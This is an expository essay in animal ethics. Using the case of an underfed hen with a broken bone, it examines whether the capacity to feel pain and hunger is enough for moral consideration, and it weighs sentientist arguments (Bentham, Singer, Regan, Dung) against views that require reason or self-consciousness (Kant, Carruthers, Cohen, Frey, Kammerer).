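# Is the capacity to feel pain and hunger enough for moral consideration, and what does self-reflection add?

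## What moral consideration, sentience and self-reflection mean

A being has moral consideration, also called moral status or moral standing, if it matters for its own sake when others decide what to do. Nearly everyone grants this to human adults, and many people grant at least some of it to dogs, cows and other animals, but philosophers disagree about what qualifies a being for it. Some hold that the capacity to feel is enough, so any being that can suffer from pain or hunger has a claim against those who would harm it. Others hold that a being must also be able to reason or be aware of itself. The answer affects animals on farms, in laboratories and in the wild, as well as human infants and people with severe cognitive impairments, who can feel but may be unable to reason or reflect on themselves.

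Suppose a hen lives in a shed. Her keeper underfeeds her, and one of her bones has broken. If hens can feel, she is hungry for much of the day and in pain when she moves. She cannot argue with the keeper or make a promise, and nobody knows for certain whether she ever thinks about her own hunger.

### What it is to matter

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* says that a being has moral status when there are moral reasons to treat it in certain ways for its own sake. If a hen has moral status, her hunger gives her keeper a reason to feed her even if nobody else benefits. The keeper may have other reasons to feed her, since a badly fed hen may lay fewer eggs and customers may object, but those reasons would exist even if she had no moral status.

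A duty to the hen herself is a direct duty. An indirect duty concerns one being but is owed to another. In *The Case for Animal Rights*, on the Animals Voice website, the philosopher Tom Regan gives the example of a neighbour who kicks your dog. On an indirect view, the neighbour has wronged you by upsetting you and damaging your property, but has wronged the dog no more than a vandal wrongs a car by smashing its windshield. Immanuel Kant, the eighteenth-century German philosopher, held a view of this kind. He says in a lecture passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral Status of Animals* that a man who shoots a dog too old to work breaks no duty to the dog, but damages his own humanity and risks becoming hard towards people. Indirect duties can be strict. If the hen belongs to someone else, a keeper who lets her starve has broken a duty to the owner. But if she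 had no owner, and her starvation upset no neighbours and did not affect the keeper's character, then on an indirect view the keeper would have done nothing wrong.

Moral agency is a separate concept. A moral agent is a being that can have duties, because it can recognise a moral claim and act on it. A newborn baby cannot do this, yet others can wrong the baby. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on animals, the beings that can recognise moral claims are not the same class as the beings that others can wrong. So the hen's inability to owe the keeper anything does not by itself show that the keeper owes her nothing. Some theories do make moral consideration depend on moral agency, but that link needs an argument.

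Full moral status is the highest degree of moral status, and most people ascribe it to human infants as well as adults. Its core is a very strong presumption against killing the being, experimenting on it or directly making it suffer. This presumption ordinarily holds even when killing one such being would save several others, and the pleasure someone might take in the killing does not count as a reason for it at all. Some philosophers add a strong reason to help beings with full status and a strong reason to treat them fairly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on moral status gives the contrasting example of a farmer who "need not worry about being fair" when handing out food to cows and chickens. Even if that is right, a farmer who lets a hen go hungry may wrong her, because the hunger is bad for her whatever the others get.

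Not all philosophers accept that moral status comes in degrees. Kant and Regan recognize only one moral status, which carries the full set of protections. For utilitarians, who judge actions by the total well-being they produce, a being counts if its pleasures and pains go into the total. They can add that we owe it to the being to include them, but their theory does not require this. A utilitarian and a defender of animal rights may therefore agree that the hen counts but mean different things by it. Agreeing that she counts also does not settle what the keeper may do. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Theories of Moral Considerability* (2022) points out that someone could know that animals deserve moral consideration and still not know whether eating meat is wrong, because that depends on whether animals have rights and how their interests weigh against others.

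The capacity to feel is enough, or sufficient, for moral consideration if every being that has it qualifies. It is necessary if no being can qualify without it. Regan compares the case to voting, where we can know that a particular citizen may vote without knowing how many others may. In the same way, someone can hold that every being able to feel has moral consideration and remain undecided about trees and rivers. The Australian philosopher Peter Singer goes further. Browning and Birch (2022), in *Animal sentience*, read him as treating the capacity to suffer or enjoy as both sufficient and necessary for having interests that matter morally. The opposing tradition makes reason or self-consciousness necessary, which would exclude the hen however much she feels.

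### Feeling, and detecting damage

The capacity to feel is usually called sentience, a word with a wide and a narrow sense. In the wide sense, a being is sentient if it has any subjective experience, such as seeing a colour or hearing a sound. In the narrow sense, it must have experiences that feel good or bad. Browning and Birch's examples of these include pain, anxiety, boredom, hunger, thirst, pleasure, comfort and joy. We can imagine a creature that is sentient only in the wide sense, because it sees and hears but never finds anything pleasant or unpleasant.

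Writers disagree about which sense of "sentience" to use. *Neurobiological emergentism* argues for the wide sense because it better fits the word's connection with feeling. Browning and Veit (2025), in *Self-Awareness and Personhood in Non-Human Animals*, also adopt the wide sense, though they grant that only good and bad experiences bear on suffering and moral status. The narrow sense fits Jeremy Bentham's criterion, the ability to suffer, and this report uses that sense from here on.

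Pain in turn differs from nociception, the detection of damaging stimuli by nerves. Nociception can set off a reflex without any feeling. A surgeon's knife still excites these nerves in a patient under general anaesthetic, who feels nothing. The International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP) defines pain as an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience of the kind that goes with actual or potential tissue damage. In its notes, the IASP adds that activity in sensory neurons is not enough to establish pain. So if the hen jerks away when somebody presses on the break, nociception alone could explain the jerk, and we would need further evidence to show that the break hurts her.

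According to UCSF's *Nociception versus Pain*, a central change in the 2020 revision of the definition of pain was to replace wording that had relied on a person's ability to describe the experience. According to the notes to the definition, an inability to communicate does not rule out pain in a human or an animal.

### Pain and hunger compared

*The neural representation of the physiological condition of the body* groups pain with hunger, thirst, itch and temperature as feelings from the body. Pain warns of a condition that the body's automatic controls cannot correct alone, so the animal has to act. Hunger, like pain, has an unfelt counterpart. *Conscious and unconscious processes in vision and homeostasis* describes how, when food runs short, certain neurons in the brain become active and produce the feeling of hunger, while the body also cuts its energy use, which never becomes conscious.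 An organism could in principle manage its energy this way and feel nothing. The difference between regulating energy and feeling hungry is therefore much like the difference between nociception and pain, and anyone who doubts that hens feel pain has the same grounds for doubting that they feel hunger.

Pain and hunger differ in what they signal. Pain usually signals injury, but some people are in pain when no one can find damaged tissue. Cohen, Weisman and Quintner raise this as a problem for the official definition of pain in *Paradoxes weaken the International Association for the Study of Pain definition*. Hunger signals a need. *Behavioral dissection of hunger states in Drosophila*, a study of fruit flies, separates this need-based hunger from the appeal of tasty food, which can make a well-fed animal eat. The hen's hunger is need-based. It will not heal as a broken bone may, and on short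 rations it can last for weeks, easing after each meal and then returning.

Hunger also differs from pain in how people cause it. Breaking a hen's bone generally takes an act or an accident, but a keeper can make her hungry by doing nothing. This could matter a great deal because, on most accounts of moral status, the reason not to harm a being is stronger than the reason to help it. If leaving the trough empty were merely a failure to help, the hen's claim to food would be weaker than her claim not to be kicked.

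The keeper cannot easily use this defence. Having shut the hen in, away from the seeds and insects she might have found for herself, the keeper harms her by not feeding her. Someone who walks past a starving wild bird has not cut it off from food. The keeper has also taken on a role that creates duties of its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on moral status distinguishes such duties from those based on moral status. For example, a parent has a special reason not to kill their own child, in addition to the reason everyone has. Much of what the keeper owes the hen may therefore come from keeping her rather than from her moral status.

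The hen's hunger might also dull the pain of her broken bone a little. In people, hunger and the sight of food can slightly and briefly reduce pain, according to *Heightened eating drive and visual food stimuli attenuate central nociceptive processing*. *The analgesic effect of refeeding on acute and chronic inflammatory pain* treats it as well established that fasting or eating less dulls pain in animal experiments. This doesn't excuse the short rations, but a keeper who judged her condition only by signs of pain could miss much of what is wrong.

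### Self-awareness, self-reflection and persons

Self-awareness includes several abilities, one of which is self-reflection. In *Self-awareness in animals*, the philosopher David DeGrazia (2009) describes the most basic kind, bodily self-awareness. This is an awareness of one's own body as different from everything else, because one feels things in it and can move it at will. An infant acquires it by finding that she feels something in both hand and foot when she grabs her foot, but only in her hand when she grabs a block. DeGrazia counts pain and hunger among the sensations that make up this awareness and suggests that most or all sentient animals have it. Researchers often use mirrors to test for a more demanding form of bodily self-awareness.

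In his later chapter *Animal Self-Awareness*, DeGrazia imagines a creature that feels hunger, thirst and pain but responds to each mechanically, with no sense of itself as a distinct thing that persists and can act. Such a creature would be sentient but lack bodily self-awareness in his fuller sense. Whether any real animal is like this is an empirical question.

On DeGrazia's account, social self-awareness is awareness of one's place among others, such as who ranks above me, who is my ally and who groomed me yesterday. Browning and Veit's stricter account requires awareness of others as separate subjects with minds of their own. A hen might meet only DeGrazia's standard. Chickens recognise many individuals in their social hierarchies and manoeuvre among them, but this doesn't show that a hen has any idea what another hen is thinking.

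Self-reflection means introspective self-awareness, the ability to notice and think about one's own mental states. DeGrazia gives the example of a newborn who is assumed to have no sense of herself yet. She feels pain without being aware that she is feeling it. The hen could also be hungry without ever noticing that she is hungry. But DeGrazia thinks a creature that is aware of itself as the subject of bodily feelings will ordinarily notice those feelings too. If he is right, a minimal form of self-reflection is common among animals. His later chapter adds a fourth kind of self-awareness, narrative identity, which is a sense of one's life as a kind of story. Children seem to develop it at three or four, and it may be exclusively human.

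Philosophers often use "person" to mean a being that has a sense of itself as lasting through time and has goals of its own. In this sense, a newborn human is not yet a person, while an ape or a dolphin might be one. Browning and Veit hold that personhood consists of a set of capacities and comes in degrees. Other writers use "person" to mean a being with full moral status. "Only persons have full moral status" is then true by definition, so it can seem to settle who has that status without showing which capacities matter.

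### Three different questions

The keeper might defend the short rations by saying that the hen doesn't know what is happening to her. That could mean any of three things.

The keeper may mean that the hen feels hungry, but that her hunger gives nobody a duty to her because she cannot reflect on it. This is an ethical claim, that a being needs self-reflection to matter morally. The keeper may instead mean that the hen does not feel hungry at all, because a being feels a state only if it can in some way be aware of being in it. This is a claim about minds, that a being needs self-reflection to feel. Or the keeper may accept that the hen feels hungry and that her hunger matters, but hold that it matters less than a person's would.

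People can easily confuse these claims, partly because "consciousness" has more than one meaning. Browning and Veit point out that in everyday speech it often means the ability to reflect on one's own mind, whereas philosophers usually mean any subjective experience. Someone who hears that hens lack consciousness in the everyday sense may conclude that they feel nothing. Browning and Veit also quote a reading of the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas that could cause similar confusion. It holds that animal suffering is no real problem because it is "not rationally experienced". Out of context, the phrase could mean that animals do not truly suffer, or that they do but their suffering does not count. Browning and Veit give it only the second meaning.

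The claims also affect one another to different degrees. If feeling required reflection, and hens could not reflect, then even someone who thinks only the capacity to suffer matters would have to agree that the keeper owes them no food. But showing that hens feel hunger would not refute the ethical claim, because the keeper could admit the hunger and still deny a duty to feed them. Someone who rejects both the ethical claim and the claim about minds may still think that a person's hunger matters more than a hen's.

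That last thought can mean two things. A being that reflects may have more to lose. For example, a prisoner on short rations can dread the coming weeks, and that dread is a harm on top of the hunger. Or a harm that is equally bad for a person and an animal may count for more when it happens to the person, which is a claim about degrees of moral status. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on moral status separates the two using the example of death. Singer and the American philosopher Jeff McMahan both think that death is usually much worse for a human adult than for a rabbit, so there is a stronger reason to save the human. But the human's greater loss could fully explain why that reason is stronger, even if the human and the rabbit had the same moral status. To test for a difference in status, one would have to hold the loss fixed, say by supposing that the hen's broken bone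 and the keeper's broken arm hurt equally, and then ask whether the keeper's pain counts for more.

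## The argument from the capacity to suffer to a duty not to harm

People who think the hen's hunger is enough to put her keeper under a duty usually reason along these lines:

1. Pain and hunger feel bad to the being that has them.
2. What feels bad to a being sets back one of its interests.
3. An interest gives every moral agent some reason not to set it back, whoever has the interest.
4. So causing pain or hunger without adequate justification is wrong.

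No step in the argument depends on reason, speech or self-reflection, so it applies to any being that can feel, even one that lacks all three. Philosophers rarely deny that pain feels bad. They disagree more about what an interest is, and most of all about why one being's interest should give anyone else a reason to act.

### From feeling to interest

The opening claim looks almost trivial, since the official definition of pain calls it unpleasant, but there are possible exceptions. In *Preserving the Normative Significance of Sentience*, the philosopher Leonard Dung mentions masochists and people with pain asymbolia, a rare condition in which patients report pain but don't seem to mind it. DeGrazia (2020), in *Sentience and Consciousness as Bases for Attributing Interests and Moral Status*, describes two largely separate systems in human pain. One conveys the location and strength of a harmful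 stimulus, while the other registers unpleasantness and moves the person to act. So a sensation of pain could in principle occur without bothering anyone. Mild hunger can also be agreeable, for example before a good dinner. The argument covers only pain and hunger that do feel bad, and weeks of short rations would presumably feel bad to any animal that feels hunger. Whether hens feel hunger is an empirical question. DeGrazia, who looked at pain rather than hunger, thinks it far more reasonable to believe that birds are sentient than that they are not.

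For this argument, an interest is anything in which a being has a stake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on animals stresses that interests include more than what the being wants. The hen has an interest in not catching a disease she has never heard of. She can therefore have interests without having the idea of an interest or any view of her own life.

Philosophers disagree about what makes a life go well, but the disagreement matters little to this argument. Hedonists think pain is bad in itself. Preference theorists think a hen's pain is bad for her because she wants it to stop. Others list things that are good for a being whether or not it wants them, such as freedom or friendship, and they usually include pleasure. A theory of welfare would be strange if it implied that a hen's constant hunger made no difference to how well her life was going.

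The claim that feeling is the only source of interests is more seriously disputed. Van der Deijl (2025) notes in *Sentientism and the Welfare Level View* that knowledge and achievement are often thought to make a life better, and that a robot that beats the best human Go player might have both without feeling anything. If so, some beings that feel nothing may have interests. That wouldn't help the keeper, because the argument depends only on the claim that beings with bad feelings have an interest in being rid of them.

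A well-fed hen asleep on her perch isn't suffering, yet her keeper has a reason not to break her bones tomorrow. It seems natural to explain this by her *capacity* to suffer. Van der Deijl doubts that a capacity can be the basis of moral status, because capacities come in degrees, whereas a being either has moral status or lacks it. He imagines a woman whom an illness has left conscious but unable to have good or bad experiences until she gets treatment. Requiring a capacity that is ready for use would exclude her, which seems wrong, but accepting any capacity that might develop later would include a frozen embryo, which has never been conscious. He proposes that a being has moral status if it has any level of welfare, even zero. An ordinary hen meets this condition as well as the capacity condition.

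### From interest to a reason for everyone

So far the argument shows only that hunger is bad for the hen. It must also show that the keeper has a reason to care about that before it can establish a duty.

The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham, one of the founders of utilitarianism, asks in *A Utilitarian View* why the law protected people from torment but not animals. The text is an excerpt from his *Principles of Morals and Legislation* of 1789. He answers that laws grew out of mutual fear, and animals were less able than men to make themselves feared. This explains the neglect but does not justify it. Bentham then compares animals with slaves, whom the law in many places still treated as English law treated animals. The French, he says, have already seen that black skin is no reason to leave a human being at the mercy of a tormentor. He thinks people may one day see that the number of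 a creature's legs, the hairiness of its skin and the shape of the end of its spine are equally poor reasons.

Bentham next considers reason and speech. He points out that a grown horse or dog is more rational and better company than a month-old baby. But he thinks it would make no difference if horses were duller than babies. He says the question to ask about animals is not "Can they reason? nor, Can they talk? but, Can they suffer?"

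Bentham argues by elimination. He assumes that tormenting a slave or a baby wrongs them, and challenges the reader to find a difference that would excuse tormenting a horse. The challenge is a good one because reason matters for some purposes, but it's much harder to see how it affects whether burning someone wrongs them. Someone who can't understand a contract can't be bound by it, and someone who can't understand an election has little use for a vote, but neither needs to understand anything to be hurt by a burn. Still, the argument rules out only the differences it has considered, and defenders of the rival view think they have a better candidate.

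Singer turned Bentham's challenge into a general principle. In *All Animals Are Equal*, Singer (1986) starts from the movements against racial and sexual discrimination and argues that the principle behind them, equal consideration of interests, extends beyond human beings. Under this principle, similar interests get equal weight regardless of who has them. He writes elsewhere that "an interest is an interest, whoever's interest it may be". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his comparison between racists, who give more weight to the interests of their own race, and speciesists, who do the same for their own species.

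According to the lecture notes *Peter Singer*, Singer answers the objection that humans and animals differ, above all in intelligence, by pointing out that humans also differ from one another. If equality required people to be alike, a clever person and a slow one would not be moral equals. Most of us think they are, so equality must concern how we weigh people's interests, whatever their abilities. If we accept this for humans, we need a further reason not to extend it to animals such as hens.

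The argument requires only that the hen's hunger give the keeper some reason not to starve her. Singer makes the stronger claim of equal consideration, that her hunger gives the keeper as much reason as equally bad hunger in a person would. Someone who rejects this claim and thinks a hen's pain counts for a half or a tenth as much as similar human pain could still conclude that the keeper must not starve her to save a few coins.

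### When causing pain is wrong

A reason against doing something doesn't make it wrong, since there may be better reasons for doing it. The argument therefore also relies on the unstated principle that an act is wrong if there is a moral reason against it and no adequate reason for it.

If a vet has to handle the hen's broken wing to set it, and the handling hurts, the vet has a reason against causing that pain but a better reason for causing it, because the hen will suffer less afterwards. The short rations, by contrast, do not benefit her. If the keeper merely wants to spend less on feed, the case against them is easy to make. If the harvest has failed and the keeper's children will go hungry unless they eat some of the hen's grain, the keeper has a serious justification, though probably also a duty to look for another way of feeding her, or to let her out to forage.

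One way to handle such conflicts, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is to rank interests as crucial, important, replaceable or trivial and let the weightier kind prevail. Not suffering is at least important, and perhaps crucial. Enjoying one food rather than another looks replaceable when plenty of others are available. A utilitarian will instead add up all the interests that a practice serves and frustrates, so in principle a very large number of small human benefits could outweigh the hen's hunger. People who accept the argument can therefore disagree about particular farms, but they must agree that the hen's hunger needs a justification.

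### Regan's more demanding condition

Tom Regan thought this way of counting left out the animal itself. In his essay *The Case for Animal Rights*, he compares the individual, as utilitarians see it, to a cup. The sweet or bitter liquid in the cup has positive or negative value, but the cup has none. He argues instead that certain individuals have inherent value, which does not depend on how useful they are or how much pleasure their lives contain.

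Regan ascribes this value to the experiencing subjects of a life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his account of them as beings that "want and prefer things, believe and feel things, recall and expect things". Their welfare matters to them, whatever others think of it. His account includes pleasure and pain, but also belief, memory and expectation, which Bentham's question leaves out. A very simple animal might feel pain when injured but have no other mental life, including no memory of past injuries or expectation of future ones. It would count on Bentham's view because it can suffer, but it would not be a subject of a life on Regan's account, so his argument does not establish that it has rights.

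The hen is a less clear case. She plainly behaves as if she wants food. Whether she also has beliefs about the trough and expects the keeper at a certain hour depends on what animals learn and remember, and a philosopher can't settle that by defining terms.

Regan's stricter condition supports a stronger conclusion. According to the lecture notes *Tom Regan, Case for Animal Rights*, his main complaint against utilitarians is that their view lets a good enough end justify any evil means. His example is the murder of a rich, disagreeable aunt whose money would do a great deal of good. Regan thinks the murder would be wrong even if it produced the best outcome overall, because it treats her as a mere means, and he says the same about subjects of a life that are not human. If the hen is one of them, the keeper may not treat her as a device for producing eggs, however many people enjoy the eggs.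 The argument from suffering supports a much weaker conclusion, but the two are compatible. A follower of Regan can accept that the hen's pain gives the keeper a reason while thinking it only part of what the keeper owes her.

### What the conclusion leaves open

Bentham thought that people may eat animals. Earlier in the paragraph that ends with his famous question, he writes that we are better off for eating them and they are none the worse, since they don't anticipate future misery long in advance and the death we give them can be quicker than a natural one. He also allowed killing animals that are a nuisance, but he found no justification for tormenting them. Premises about pain and hunger don't settle whether he was right that death leaves an animal no worse off. Van der Deijl likewise notes that moral status does not entail a right to life.

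It also does not follow that animals should get the same treatment as people. Contrary to a common objection to Singer, equal consideration does not require sending animals to college or giving them the vote, because a hen has no interest in voting. She does have an interest in grain and perhaps in a dust bath, which her keeper does not need.

The argument also permits causing pain for a good reason, as the vet's case shows, and it gives no objection to harms that nobody feels. Some philosophers have proposed breeding or engineering farm animals that can't feel pain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, hedonism leads naturally to this proposal, and many people recoil from it. Anyone who thinks a caged hen that can't feel pain would still be missing something, such as freedom of movement, needs a fuller account of the hen's interests than the argument supplies.

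### Facts about feeling, and duties

One objection is that an animal's hunger is a fact about the animal, and no duty follows from a fact alone. This objection goes back to the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who complained that writers on morals slide from claims about what *is* the case to claims about what *ought* to be.

The fact that a being can feel does not by itself create a duty, but the argument doesn't assume that it does. It derives the duty from facts about feeling together with the moral claim that interests give everyone a reason. The rival view also needs a moral premise, since the fact that someone can reason does not by itself create duties either. The objection therefore doesn't favour either side, but it does show that a defender of the argument has to justify its moral claim.

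François Kammerer sharpens the complaint in *Ethics without sentience*. He thinks researchers use sentience as a "black box" that turns moral questions into factual ones. In his view, they agree that sentient creatures matter, disagree widely about what sentience is, and seldom ask how it could make a creature matter morally. He compares them to people who agree that we must obey God's will but disagree about what God wants.

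Dung supports the moral premise with particular cases. Suppose two patients have the same operation with the same results, but only one has an anaesthetic. Something much worse has happened to the other, and the only difference is what they felt. The premise also explains duties that people already accept, such as the duty to use the anaesthetic. These points don't prove the premise, but they support it in the way moral principles are normally supported, by showing that it fits firm judgments about cases and makes sense of them together.

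### Whose reason is it?

Someone might accept that hunger gives a hen a reason to look for food but deny that it gives her keeper a reason to provide any. Kammerer distinguishes between something being bad *for* the one who undergoes it and being bad outright, so that the world is worse for containing it. Pain is plainly bad for the sufferer. It is a further claim that pain is also bad outright, and a determined egoist will reject it.

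The usual reply starts from what we expect of others. If you are lying in the road with a broken leg, you think the driver coming towards you has a reason to brake, and that this reason comes from your pain and not just from the driver's own interests. But the only special thing about your pain is that it is yours, and other people's pain is theirs in the same way. To think that your pain gives strangers a reason and theirs gives you none, you would need to point to a relevant difference. Even Christine Korsgaard, a philosopher in the Kantian tradition, holds that an animal's cries give us a reason to change its condition.

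The egoist can consistently stop expecting anything of the driver and hold that each person's pain gives a reason only to that person. This position is hard to refute, but it abolishes duties to human strangers as well as to hens, except where those duties serve one's own interests. Few critics of animal ethics want that. Most hold that other people's pain gives us reasons and the hen's doesn't, or that such reasons arise only among beings who could make agreements with one another. They must then explain why the capacity to reason or to make agreements should decide whose pain matters.

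### Does introspection show that pain is bad?

Most people would say they know pain is bad because they have felt it. Kammerer's main argument is about this answer. He discusses conscious experience in general, the wide sense of "sentience", with pain as his central example.

Kammerer assumes that the mind is entirely material. When we attend to our own experiences, though, they don't seem material. A pain seems simple, directly known, and quite unlike activity in a network of cells. So either felt experience, understood in that way, doesn't exist and only seems to, or it exists but is very different from how it appears. Kammerer prefers the first view, called strong illusionism. If the second is right, we have a mistaken idea of what pain is because we relied on introspection, our ability to observe our own minds. Kammerer infers that we should then not put much trust in our introspective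 judgment that pain is bad.

He concludes only that the badness of pain loses the special certainty people ascribe to it and becomes one moral impression among many, to be held with caution. As a reason for caution, he notes that most ancient Greeks seem to have thought slavery perfectly acceptable. He doesn't claim to have shown that pain is harmless.

Dung replies that introspection is more reliable about some things than others. People generally know when they are in pain and when they seem to see a red tomato, and a materialist has no reason to deny this. The errors Kammerer relies on all make experience look non-physical. Dung thinks the judgment that pain is bad is different because it is neutral about what pain is made of. It amounts to "Whatever this is, this is really bad", which a person could think about a brain process without contradiction.

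In *Sentientism still under threat*, Kammerer (2024) answers that a belief held as certain is easier to damage than a modest one. For example, finding a mistake in the Bible undermines the belief that it is infallible, but not the belief that it contains some history. He adds that pain's badness seemed beyond doubt largely because we seemed to know pain directly, and that direct knowledge is one of the things introspection gets wrong. He also thinks Dung's claim, that conscious experience matters in some cases, is too weak, because Kammerer was attacking the view that it matters in a distinctive way, far more than similar processes without feeling. But he admits that the amount of damage is hard to assess and that his comparisons are unlikely to settle the matter.

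I think both are partly right.

Kammerer's reply weakens any argument that starts from the certainty that pain is bad. But the argument about the hen requires only that her pain give the keeper some reason, and a belief can be open to doubt and still be well enough supported to act on. The belief that slavery is wrong is also a moral impression, and nobody suspends it while philosophers study introspection. Dung's comparison of the two operations adds some support, though Kammerer would say that our reactions to such cases draw on the same misleading picture of experience.

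Another of Kammerer's arguments bears directly on birds. If experience is not what it seems, then the word "conscious" must refer to whatever process in human brains accompanies our reports of experience. Other animals have processes that resemble ours in some respects and differ in others. A bird's brain, for example, may perform much the same functions without a cortex. Kammerer thinks there may often be no fact about whether such a process is similar enough to count as conscious, and he finds it unacceptable that an animal's moral status should depend on how we decide to use a word.

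Dung answers that our shared beliefs about what consciousness does can help fix what "consciousness" refers to, much as "the clear liquid that freezes at zero degrees" helps pick out water. Some borderline cases would remain, but he points out that the same is true of rationality or any other basis of moral status. Kammerer responds that our shared beliefs conflict. Many people think that a nation whose people passed signals to one another like brain cells would not be conscious, which suggests that the biological material matters. Many also think that someone whose brain cells were gradually replaced by silicon parts would stay conscious, which suggests that it doesn't. This is a fair objection, and it leaves Dung's claim that borderline cases are rare without much support.

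Even so, the keeper gains little if Kammerer is right. *Defending Sentientism* notes that illusionists such as Keith Frankish and Daniel Dennett do not deny that suffering exists, only that it is what people ordinarily take it to be. Kammerer himself suggests basing animal ethics on desires, which researchers can identify by their effects, without relying on introspection. An animal's pain is then bad because the animal wants it to stop, sometimes very much, and it doesn't stop. The keeper would have a reason to fill the trough because the hen wants food, whether or not anyone can say what her hunger feels like.

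## The view that reason or self-consciousness is required

Most philosophers who deny that the keeper owes the hen anything accept that she can suffer, and agree with Bentham that hunger is bad for her. But they think a being's suffering creates obligations for other people only if that being can reason, make agreements or think of itself as "I". Their arguments for this differ, and some exclude fewer beings from moral consideration than people suppose.

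### Kant on persons and things

Kant divides beings into persons and things. Rational beings are persons, or ends in themselves, and nobody may use them merely as tools. Beings without reason have value only as means to what persons want. Kant also connects a person's rank with self-consciousness. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on animals, he writes that having the representation "I" raises a human being "infinitely above all the other beings on earth".

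On Korsgaard's reading of Kant in *Medical Research on Animals and the Question of Moral Standing*, rational beings count because of what they commit themselves to when they choose, not because reason is a precious quality that makes its owners valuable. Suppose the keeper decides to eat some bread because it is good for him. A rational being pursues only what it can regard as worth pursuing, so he must treat his eating the bread as good absolutely, meaning that any rational being should respect it. He demands that others not snatch the bread, and perhaps that they help him if he has none. Other people make the same demands on him. In this way rational beings make laws for one another, and Kant calls the community they form the Kingdom of Ends.

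Self-reflection allows a being to join the moral community. A lower animal's attention, Korsgaard writes in an earlier book, is "fixed on the world". A hungry hen pecks, but her keeper can notice his own hunger and ask whether it is a good enough reason to take his neighbour's loaf. Only a being that can ask this question can bind itself by the answer, and Kant thinks only beings that can make and obey such laws belong to the moral community. The hen's hunger moves her to act, but she cannot turn it into a demand that others should respect.

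For Kant, the duty not to be cruel to animals is only indirect, because it rests on his prediction that such cruelty hardens people towards one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on moral status notes that the same argument could be used to protect humans who cannot reason, but it seems even less adequate for them. Whipping a severely brain-damaged child may well make someone crueller to other people, but that is hardly the main thing wrong with it.

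### Carruthers on what rational agents would agree to

Contractualists think moral rules are the rules rational agents would agree on under suitable conditions. Peter Carruthers, in *The Animals Issue*, uses this theory to argue that all humans have moral standing and no animals do. He assumes for the sake of argument that most animals have conscious feelings like ours, although his own theory of consciousness probably implies that they don't.

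He defines a rational agent as a being that can govern its behaviour by universal rules, such as "Don't tell lies", and can think about what would happen if most people in a community adopted a given rule. He thinks even chimpanzees and gorillas fall short. If some animal met the definition, or if rational Martians existed, he would grant them full standing.

Carruthers considers two versions of the agreement. In John Rawls's version, people choose rules out of self-interest from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own talents, tastes or place in society. In T. M. Scanlon's version, people know who they are but want to reach a free agreement, and a rule is acceptable only if nobody who shares that aim could reasonably reject it. In both versions, Carruthers does not let the parties appeal to moral beliefs, because the agreement is supposed to produce morality. They therefore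 cannot assume that the hen's pain matters, and she isn't there to object to a rule that ignores it. A rule protecting her would burden the others, and Carruthers thinks some of them would veto it.

The parties could appoint someone to speak for the animals, as a lawyer might represent a pet in a dispute over a will, but Carruthers replies that they would have no motive to do so unless they already believed that animals deserved protection. Regan proposed instead that the veil should hide a person's species, so that people would choose rules knowing that they might turn out to be hens. Carruthers replies that the veil is meant to hide features that people widely regard as morally irrelevant, such as race and gender, and that most people do not regard species this way.

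The reply to Regan is weak because it lets common moral opinion shape the veil after barring the parties from relying on their own moral opinions. Carruthers sees the problem and says that Scanlon's version goes deeper, since there a rule favouring men fails because women would veto it. But the hen has no veto, and her defenders dispute exactly this feature of the theory. Norcross similarly complains that all the well-known contract theories beg the question against animals. A contractualist can answer that every moral theory has to start somewhere, and that this one explains well why moral rules bind the people who have to follow them, but it doesn't explain as well why the rules should protect only those who could have helped to write them.

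Carruthers gives a careful account of indirect duties. He imagines turning a corner and finding teenagers about to set fire to a cat, which might be wrong because it upsets animal lovers. To test this explanation, he imagines Astrid, a rich woman who leaves Earth forever in a rocket without a radio and, out of boredom, uses her cat as a dartboard. Nobody will ever find out, but most of us think what she does is very wrong.

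Carruthers thinks the act is wrong because it shows that Astrid is cruel. He thinks we sometimes judge acts by what they reveal about a person, even when the acts do no harm. His example is a doctor who sees a man collapse in a hotel full of doctors and goes on drinking her martini. The man gets help at once, so her inaction doesn't harm him, but it shows that she is callous. On Carruthers's account, rational agents would want one another to be kind as well as law-abiding, because people sometimes need a stranger's help. A kind person helps an injured cat for the cat's sake, but kindness is a virtue because of how kind people treat other humans.

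The account works only where kindness to animals and kindness to people go together, and Carruthers thinks this depends on culture. In the West, many people treat pets as members of the family, and parents teach children not to be cruel by telling them not to pull out the cat's whiskers. Elsewhere people may have one attitude without the other. He accepts that a person in such a culture who slowly strangled a dog to improve the taste of the meat would not be displaying cruelty. By the same reasoning, if a keeper's community regarded hens purely as a source of eggs, starving one might reveal nothing bad about the keeper. It would then not be wrong on Carruthers's theory, even though the hen would be just as hungry as one starved anywhere else.

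### Cohen on rights and Frey on interests

The American philosopher Carl Cohen is often listed among those who deny that animals count. Cohen (1986), in *The Case for the Use of Animals in Biomedical Research*, defines a right as a claim, or potential claim, that one party may exercise against another, and argues that such claims make sense only among moral agents. In his view, anyone who has rights must be able to understand rules that bind everyone, including themselves, and to see that justice may conflict with their own interests. Wolves cooperate and monkeys care for their young, but he thinks neither can judge that an act ought not to be done, so to him it makes no sense to ask whether a baby zebra has a right not to be eaten by a lion.

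If Cohen is right, being able to feel pain does not give the hen rights, because feeling pain is different from being able to make and answer moral claims. But he thinks we still have duties concerning her pain, because many obligations do not correspond to any right, even though every right creates an obligation. His dog has no right to exercise or veterinary care, he says, but he is obliged to provide both. He also says animals "surely ought not to be made to suffer needlessly", and he doesn't trace this duty to the feelings of owners or the character of the person who causes the suffering. The hen could therefore have no rights in Cohen's sense and still matter for her own sake. He concludes that scientists should use more animals in research to spare human subjects, but this also depends on his claims that human pain counts for more and that the benefits of research are enormous.

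In *Interests and Rights* (1980), the philosopher R. G. Frey objected to the argument from suffering by denying that animals have interests of the morally important kind. Oil is good for a tractor, but a tractor wants nothing and nobody has duties to it. So Frey thought that the interests that matter must involve wanting something. He argued that to want something you must believe that you lack it, and that to believe this is to hold a sentence true, such as "I have no grain". Animals have no language, so he concluded that they hold no sentences true and therefore have no beliefs, desires or interests in the sense that matters.

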